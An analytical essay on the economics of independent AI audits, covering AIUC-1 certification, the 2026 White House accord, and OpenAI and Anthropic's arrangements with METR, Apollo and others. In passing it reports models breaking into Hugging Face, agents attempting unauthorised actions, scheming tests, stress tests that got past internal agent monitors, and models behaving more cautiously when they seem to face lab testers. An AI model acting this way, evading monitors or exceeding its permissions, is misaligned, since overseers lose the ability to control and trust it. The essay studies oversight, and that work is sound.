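Only two of the 49 requirements, the Society ones, are mainly meant to protect third parties. The checks on them are weak, and neither calls for outside testing. Six others require the supplier to bring in outside testers, who test whether attackers can manipulate the agent. At least every three months, the testers also look for harmful outputs, off-topic answers, invented facts, misuse of tools and any risks the customer has defined.

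Summaries of AIUC-1 differ on what its Society requirements oblige a supplier to do. In LatticeFlow AI's summary, the supplier must implement and document safeguards against misuse, while in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* it must "implement or document" them. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy requirements under both Safety and Society, and he advises buyers to ask what testing the supplier did in those areas.

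Other parts of the standard also focus on customers. A supplier must have a plan for harmful outputs that cause "significant customer harm" and another for invented answers that cost customers a lot of money. It must also examine the companies that provide its underlying models, but the listed topics are data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance, and don't include whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

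Third parties probably gain most from the requirements on unauthorised actions. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of a bank's agent that attempts a refund it has no authority to make. The bank can limit which tools the agent may use and how much it may spend, and testers can then try to make it break those limits. The bank pays for this to protect its own money, but an agent with fewer powers is also less dangerous to others.

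However, an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent that the supplier chooses. Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. A developer could have its customer-service agent certified and leave out research prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The choice of agent also affects how much the Society requirements can achieve. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it got a certificate for a voice agent that answers enquiries about homes. Its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests, according to Limebear, partly because ElevenLabs' platform already met many of the requirements. Safeguards against weapons advice protect few people on a property enquiry line, because anyone who wants that advice can ask a general-purpose chatbot. The same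 safeguards could matter a great deal on an agent that writes and runs code for any subscriber.

### Whether customers ask about catastrophic risks

The British surveys do not show whether customers ask about biological weapons, attacks on outsiders or loss of control. DSIT's 2024 report gives no figures for any of these. In the 2026 security survey, providers rated their clients' interest in secure design, development and deployment between 6.2 and 7.2 out of 10. These categories are too broad to distinguish clients who worry about being attacked from those who worry that their own systems will attack others.

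Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, has suggested that most businesses "may not have to worry" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks when they develop or buy AI. This is one seller's opinion, not survey data, but it is consistent with buyers' incentives, since most buyers gain little from tests for these dangers.

Most contracts and supplier questionnaires are private, so customers may be asking for more than the public evidence shows. A bank could privately ask a developer how well its models can hack, and a cloud company could refuse to host a model until it had seen the results of containment tests. Large customers like these have the most bargaining power and the least need to rely on a standard certificate. Public standards may therefore be better evidence of what ordinary business customers want than of what the largest ones can demand.

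The Society requirements in AIUC-1 are also ambiguous evidence of demand. AIUC may have included them because customers asked for them, or because it thought a serious standard should have them.

### Customers who answer to regulators or the public

Some customers have duties to people outside the contract, and these duties can become requirements for their suppliers. A hospital, for example, is responsible for its patients' care and can demand evidence that diagnostic software works.

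Such customers seem to be an important part of the market. DSIT found that specialist assurance firms sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies. TechUK reports growing demand for independent checks in defence, finance, health and social care, justice and education, and says procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1*, describes similar pressure from regulated industries and large buyers. TechUK represents technology companies, though, and Sigman works for Schellman, which carries out AIUC-1 audits, so both have an interest in a growing market.

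Finance shows how far these duties could reach. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance on AI discusses both banks' rights to audit their suppliers and audits that several institutions share. In its response, AIUC suggested that the evidence for a high-risk system could include tests of fairness and of whether people can challenge a decision and obtain redress. It also wanted banks and regulators to track how many institutions depend on the same model, since a fault in that model could affect them all at once. The resulting disruption could harm people who had never dealt with any of those banks.

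AIUC recommended these checks to a regulator, and it sells assurance, so it could profit from them. Its response is good evidence of what banks might ask for under regulatory pressure, but weak evidence of what they already buy.

Legal duties also make it harder to tell how much of the demand is voluntary. DSIT cites research by a group of British regulators suggesting that more assurance buyers are looking to foreign laws, including New York's law on bias audits, when choosing what to buy. Those audits can protect job applicants, but the employers who pay for them might not have asked for them without the law. In the 2026 security survey, over half of providers also named regulation as a reason for clients' interest.

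Governments can also set conditions as customers. In 2024 DSIT was developing AI Management Essentials, a basic set of good practices drawn partly from ISO/IEC 42001, and hoped to include it in government purchasing rules. That could push suppliers to consider risks to the public that a private customer would ignore. But AI Management Essentials is a self-assessment, so a supplier can complete it without an outside auditor.

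A regulated customer will usually want an audit to cover its regulator's concerns, such as patient safety or the stability of banks. It will also want checks on the system it uses. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a bank has its agent under control, because the agent's tools, permissions and instructions also matter. The bank is right to want all of these tested, but the limits it puts on its agent do not apply to a criminal who uses the same model through another account.

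## Why developers accept outside assessments that customers do not ask for

Frontier developers have let outsiders test for harms to third parties since at least March 2023, when the nonprofit METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess GPT-4 and Claude. Some later tests covered dangers that few customers ask about. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sabotage and for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than other recent OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that broke into Hugging Face that same month, but Apollo's finding may still have been right, because the models used for comparison could have had the same faults.

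METR had run a broader exercise in February and March, in which it assessed whole companies and so could look at models that no customer had used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning those models write out before answering. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. Each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose.

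No law required most of these outside assessments, and a business that wants a reliable coding assistant gains little from them, so developers must have had other reasons for accepting them.

### Reputation, staff, investors and the threat of regulation

One reason is that developers want expert help. Before the 2026 incidents, OpenAI described outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company finds its own tests too convincing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, adds that outsiders can supply knowledge a developer lacks, for example in highly specialised or classified fields. A developer that wants this help has good reason to choose a competent assessor but no particular reason to publish the findings. The Forum also lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look.

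Developers also want the public to trust them. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the public deserved assurance that American AI companies would act responsibly, and that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. A company that buys an audit for its reputation gets some of the benefit when it announces the audit, before the auditors have found anything.

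Employees can pressure a developer on behalf of outsiders. The Portuguese-language report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026) describes how safety researchers left both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and accused the industry of racing towards superintelligence without enough control. A company that competes for scarce researchers has to take such departures seriously. But it can also dismiss its critics, and that autumn OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety.

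The evidence that investors played a part is circumstantial. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, and OpenAI was preparing its own filing, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). On 12 September, the day he promised to let in outside evaluators, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because OpenAI had too much to do, including on safety. Companies about to sell shares have the reason for buying an audit that Jensen and Meckling gave, since nervous investors pay less. Those investors would mostly worry about harm to outsiders that could lead to lawsuits, lost sales or new laws.

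A developer that bears none of the harm can still find an audit worth buying if it fears new laws. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer sees a 30% chance of a law that would cost it $500 million, and that a convincing voluntary audit would cut the chance to 20%. The audit is worth $50 million to the developer, however much harm it prevents. If an election then lowers the chance of the law to 5%, and an audit could only cut it to 4%, the audit is worth $5 million, even though the danger to third parties has not changed. Developers that bought no audit also benefit if the law never passes, which may be one reason companies like to commit to audits together.

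Conviction is harder to establish, since a company that only wanted good publicity would say the same things as a sincere one. Actions that go against a company's own commercial interests are better evidence. In May 2026 the White House planned to ask developers to submit their most powerful models for government review up to 90 days before release. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called President Trump to object, and the final order asked for 30 days. OpenAI had supported the 90-day version. Its rivals faced much the same public and political pressure, so the difference is probably due in part to what the companies' leaders believe, although a large developer may also expect to handle a review more easily than its competitors.

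### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) As Infosecurity Magazine reports, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

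1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
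4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The third layer is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, so a company with weak controls could pass. The accord also lets companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard points out that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the report.

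The administration thinks companies should police themselves. The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its technology and for earning public trust in it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. He called the accord "morally binding". He also argues that restrictions could stifle the technology and that the United States must stay ahead of China. Under the accord, "it may make sense to codify" the voluntary steps later if they prove useful.

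Some people close to the administration also distrust the likely auditors. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Officials have been wary of assessors' links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Anyone who shares this distrust would be reluctant to give such groups a role in law.

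This case is strongest where the public can see what a company does, because a company that wants to keep people's trust will be careful there. But much of what an auditor would examine happens out of public view. The argument about China also applies to voluntary audits. If a 90-day review would put American companies too far behind, each of them has the same reason to keep its own audit short.

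Politics affected the timing of the accord, which came five weeks before the midterm elections. Eastland describes it as an attempt to "sidestep new government rules" and reports a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. The administration had already taken a small step in June with an order seeking voluntary government reviews of new models, which expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the order partly to alarm in Washington over Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software.

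The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House met the six companies and published some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance (The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, without having been audited.

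### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the same day that California's attorney general sued the company. OpenAI presented the agreements as the first phase of a longer programme and as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They can also talk to some of the staff responsible.

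| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a broader test of monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
| Apollo Research | Six staff work inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against their developer | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
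| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI and each assessor agree on the questions in advance. METR has the most freedom because it can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to study incidents inside the company, such as the one at Hugging Face.

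Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. It is useful for outsiders to know whether these claims hold, because a model that hides its aims from its developer could harm many people who have never used it.

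Under the terms for publishing Apollo's findings, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

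### What Altman promised and what Anthropic has done

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman promised evaluators continuous, "employee-like access" so they could follow the company's safety practices.

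The November agreements fall well short of the access Altman had promised. Two of them last for months or weeks, and none gives assessors access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A compliance audit would check this, and Altman had promised the access for that purpose.

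Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's October report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined cuts. METR can publicly object to these cuts without revealing what Anthropic removed. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

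Only METR has these terms. Assessors in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. So the outsiders reviewing one of the largest dangers to third parties currently have the fewest rights, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding them after the review.

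Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership in which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That is far more than the few million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimated for even the deepest audit, but the partnership also covers work other than auditing.

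CNA's report says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. The two companies had made similar promises on the same day, but two months later METR could publish its findings about Anthropic's practices without permission, while the assessors at OpenAI had short, specific tasks.

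Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks because outsiders cannot see the risks well enough. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's French-language article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. An important difference is that Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation, while a bank cannot cancel the arrangement because regulators send the examiners.

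### Are OpenAI's terms too narrow?

Most of the criticism concerns OpenAI's control over its own assessment. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and the staff they may speak to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make an employee who has seen something worrying hesitate to contact Apollo.

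In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor can only request a document if they know or suspect that it exists. The three dismissed safety employees make a similar complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. Both have reason to resent the company, but the published terms support their main point.

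Short visits also limit what assessors can find. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Some of the restrictions also have an obvious purpose, since a stolen training method could help a competitor and details of how OpenAI monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo itself called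 the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

OpenAI's dealings with METR give this reply some support. The two had recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring together, and they have provisionally agreed on a broader test that would build on that work, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. Even a narrow stress test could make outsiders safer if it exposes weaknesses that OpenAI then fixes.

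Some critics welcomed the November agreements. Mowshowitz saw them as valuable investigations by credible partners that OpenAI had accepted voluntarily. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin considered them a reasonable first step, though he found METR's task "extremely narrow". However, OpenAI alone decides whether to take further steps. Transluce's follow-up on how test results affect release decisions is so far only an intention.

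The agreements also reflect the scandal that preceded them. All four cover models that might misbehave during training or internal use, which is roughly what happened at Hugging Face. None covers people using a model to make a biological weapon, although OpenAI has other outside testers for models it is about to release. A developer that buys assessments to restore its reputation will naturally start with the failure people have heard about, but the failures that could harm third parties most may not have happened yet.

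### When the pressure fades

Such commitments become uncertain when the politics change, as an earlier set of promises to the White House shows. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, have outsiders test the security of their systems. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Many companies evidently saw little to lose by keeping quiet, though this does not show that anyone stopped testing, and METR's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued into 2025.

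Developers can also change their promises without any change of government. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, ASL-4, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had not published the full definition when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment and that its current policy did set thresholds for ASL-4. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote when it knew less. But the people the policy protects have no say in the revision, whereas a customer with a contract could refuse new terms.

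### Which developers do least

The companies that have accepted the most scrutiny are the easiest to criticise, because they publish their terms. From March 2023 to April 2025, every assessment marked as a partnership in METR's record was of a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR assessed two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the same period, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks both "No company involvement". An outsider can test a released model without permission, but cannot see the developer's internal models, training records or plans.

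This is only one assessor's record, so other companies may have had outside checks. METR also lists xAI among the companies that have given it access, and Apollo assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026. Still, neither xAI nor Meta has announced anything like METR's position at Anthropic. They, along with Google and Nvidia, therefore have more to do to meet the December deadline than the two developers that already have assessors inside the company.

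Companies that stay out of the accord altogether seem to lose little. Nearly two dozen technology executives attended the White House lunch where six of them signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had welcomed embedded evaluators earlier in September, while warning that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. The accord imposes nothing on either company, and a customer who is content with their products has no obvious reason to leave.

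Investors do not seem to mind much either when a company resists outside checks. About two weeks after Musk lobbied against the longer government review, SpaceX was expected to begin trading at a valuation of roughly $1.25 trillion. Most of that valuation probably had little to do with AI safety, so a large company can resist checks on one part of its business without investors paying much attention.

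## Audit findings and test methods as public goods

Private buyers would probably buy too little auditing even if AI systems never harmed third parties, because much of what an audit produces is useful to people who did not pay for it. A rival developer can learn from a published finding, and any auditor can reuse a published test. The buyer earns nothing from these benefits, so it has little reason to consider them. Making developers pay for every injury they cause would not fix this, because a developer would still earn nothing for helping a competitor avoid an accident.

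An audit can produce a verdict on one company, lessons for its competitors, and test methods that other auditors can reuse. METR has published all three. In October and November 2026 it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and those reviews are mainly informative about Anthropic. Its work on internal monitoring is more widely useful. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises found new weaknesses, and any company that monitors agents can now check for similar ones.

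METR is best known for its method of measuring the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* explains. Forecasters can use the measure without paying for it.

The buyer of an audit can choose to share the verdict with only a few customers. Lessons from the audit are harder to keep private, because staff take them along when they change jobs. A test method can cost millions to develop and almost nothing to copy, so it is the closest of the three to a pure public good. But a published test can become less useful if its questions end up in a model's training data, because the model may simply have learned the answers.

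Research into faults in the tests themselves has the same problem. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who seems to be talking to them. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Every auditor needs to know this, because a model that recognises its tester may look safer than it is. A single developer that paid for the research would have received only a small part of the benefit.

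### A test method that nobody builds

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test of whether AI agents can escape from a closed environment costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of five developers. A developer that built it alone would lose $7 million, so none would build it, even though it would be worth $15 million to the five combined. A levy of $2 million on each would pay for the test and leave every developer $1 million better off.

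The table shows what happens if some developers split the cost and the others use the test for free.

| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | −$7m | $3m |
| 2 | $5m | −$2m | $3m |
| 3 | $3.3m | −$0.3m | $3m |
| 4 | $2.5m | $0.5m | $3m |
| 5 | $2m | $1m | – |

Suppose a safety test costs $10 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of five developers, whether or not they help pay for it. At least four must share the cost for paying to be worthwhile, and each would prefer that the other four pay. The five companies might still fund the test without a compulsory levy if each promises $2 million on condition that the other four pay too. Any refusal would then stop the project, and the company that refused would lose a net gain of $1 million. This gets harder with fifty companies, or if one of them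 pretends that the test is worth less to it than it is.

A testing company could also develop the method and sell it. Charging five developers $2.5 million each would bring in $12.5 million and make a profit. But the company would have to keep the method secret, since developers wouldn't pay for a test they could copy. A sixth developer that valued the test at only $1 million would not buy it, although letting it use the test would cost next to nothing. The secrecy would also keep outside researchers from checking whether the test works.

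Sometimes one company has enough at stake to pay for a test that everyone can use. If the test were worth $12 million to the largest developer, that developer would build it alone, and the others could use it for free if the developer published it. This is Haddock's argument about forests, and it works better for tests that protect a developer's own network than for tests that mostly protect third parties.

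Cooperation between developers does not lead them to account for harm to third parties. Suppose a better test costs $40 million, is worth $15 million to the five developers together, and would prevent $50 million of harm to third parties. The test is well worth building, but even developers that cooperated perfectly would not fund it.

### Why silence is sometimes bad news

A company can have good reasons to keep an audit secret. Details of a weak safeguard are useful to attackers until someone fixes it, and a description of a training method is useful to competitors. Sharing such information with an assessor also carries some risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. Publishing a bad result can also drive away customers or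 help someone sue the company.

When a company decides whether to publish, it weighs the costs against its own gains and leaves out what other people would learn. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's disclosure was embarrassing for OpenAI but showed Anthropic where to look for its own incidents.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that secrecy of this kind should collapse by itself. Suppose four developers have audit results that, if customers saw them, would make a subscription worth $40, $30, $20 and $10. If nobody publishes, customers pay the average of $25. The two best developers can get more than that by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that the remaining two subscriptions are worth $15 on average, so the $20 developer publishes as well. Only the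 worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its subscription is worth $10.

For this to work, customers must know that the company has a result, and the company must be able to withhold the result but not fake it. Publishing must cost little, and customers must care about the result and be suspicious enough of silence, which they may not be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a simple version of the game in a laboratory. The players with information revealed it when it was good and often hid it when it was bad, and the other players were not suspicious enough of silence.

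AI audits have often failed to meet these conditions. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Customers therefore could not infer from METR's silence whether the results were good or bad. METR also said that nobody should call this work an audit.

Partial disclosure is harder to interpret than silence. Anthropic, for example, can cut sensitive material from what its embedded evaluators publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since some details are dangerous to publish. But readers cannot tell whether the missing material was a trade secret or the evidence for a bad result. METR's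 right to object publicly to Anthropic's cuts helps with this problem.

The White House accord could lead customers to infer more from a company's decision not to publish audit results. Once all six companies have hired auditors, customers will know there are results to ask for, and a company that publishes nothing while its competitors publish will look worse. This pressure will be strongest on matters customers care about, so a developer can stay silent about risks that fall mostly on third parties with little harm to its business.

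### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier also decides how much to tell people. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to customers, all values equally likely, and only the seller and the certifier can tell what each product is worth. The certifier charges just under $50, gives a certificate to every seller that pays, and publishes no scores. Customers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller pays. Certified products sell for the average value of $50, nearly all of which goes to the certifier, and customers learn nothing about which products are better. If the certifier published exact scores, sellers of poor products would refuse to pay so much.

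In Lizzeri's model, when some products may be worse than useless to customers, a single certifier reveals only whether a product is better than that. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but few organisations can assess a frontier developer today. Because the model's threshold depends on a product's value to customers, a system that serves its customers well but endangers third parties would pass.

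*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) examines whether sellers or purchasers should pay for certification. Sellers with good products pay to prove their quality, so purchasers can tell that uncertified products are bad. Purchasers pay to catch bad products. If they always checked, no seller would try to pass off a bad product as good, and checking would waste money. So purchasers check only some of the time, and some bad products get through. The market is therefore more transparent when sellers pay. Certifiers also earn more that way, so Stahl and Strausz saw no need for governments to regulate who pays.

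This is a reasonable argument for having developers pay for audits of themselves. A simpler argument is that a hundred banks that each commissioned an audit of the same model would pay for much of the same work a hundred times. But Stahl and Strausz assume the certifier is honest, which is a lot to assume when the developer chooses and pays the certifier, and they count only the interests of buyers and sellers.

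### Who pays for the work now

Charities and governments pay for much of the published work on risks to third parties. METR relies mainly on donations. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and tests of monitoring systems.

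METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, wrote in an older post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that it was then open to donations from individual lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still relies on developers for access to their models and a large amount of free usage. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI.

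Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded a think tank called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) after leaving OpenAI. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The full budget comes to about $460,000 per staff member per year.

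AVERI mostly leaves auditing to others and works on things that every auditor could use. Its staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors. Brundage calls this an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*. One staff member also built BenchRisk, a tool for judging how far to trust a benchmark. AVERI accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers and from AIUC, the startup that sells AI insurance, but no donor provides most of its money.

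In Britain the government pays for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models and publishes Inspect, a free tool for building and running evaluations. DSIT (2025) allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If AISI spends this over the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, its budget for those years will rise by half. The October 2026 Budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position could then get help from investigators that neither it nor the developer had hired.

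*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes that governments develop the most sensitive tests themselves, such as tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the work may need classified information and the possible harm to outsiders is very large. For tests that need no secret information, including many on cyberattacks, it proposes that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to build some tests too. Several groups can check each other's results, and the field does not depend on one agency.

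Thurnherr and colleagues hope that this will grow into a market that can support itself, but it is hard to see who the customers would be. They point out that if developers pay for the tests, assessors need to keep them happy. Without a legal requirement, developers would also have little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect other people.

### Joint funding and antitrust law

Developers already pay into at least one common fund. AISI's Alignment Project gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard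 AI development*. The fund pays for research, not audits, but it shows that rivals will share the cost of knowledge they can all use.

In early 2026, the rival companies Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access for the same assessment, its Frontier Risk Report. They allowed METR more editorial independence than earlier assessors had. METR tentatively plans to repeat the assessment late in the year. The companies contributed access and staff time, and METR's donors paid its costs.

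But agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, which may discourage them from going further. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of US subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

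Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer also argues that safety is too important to leave to "private self-serving agreements" between the companies. Still, the plaintiffs claim a loss as customers, while many of the people a slowdown might protect don't have a subscription.

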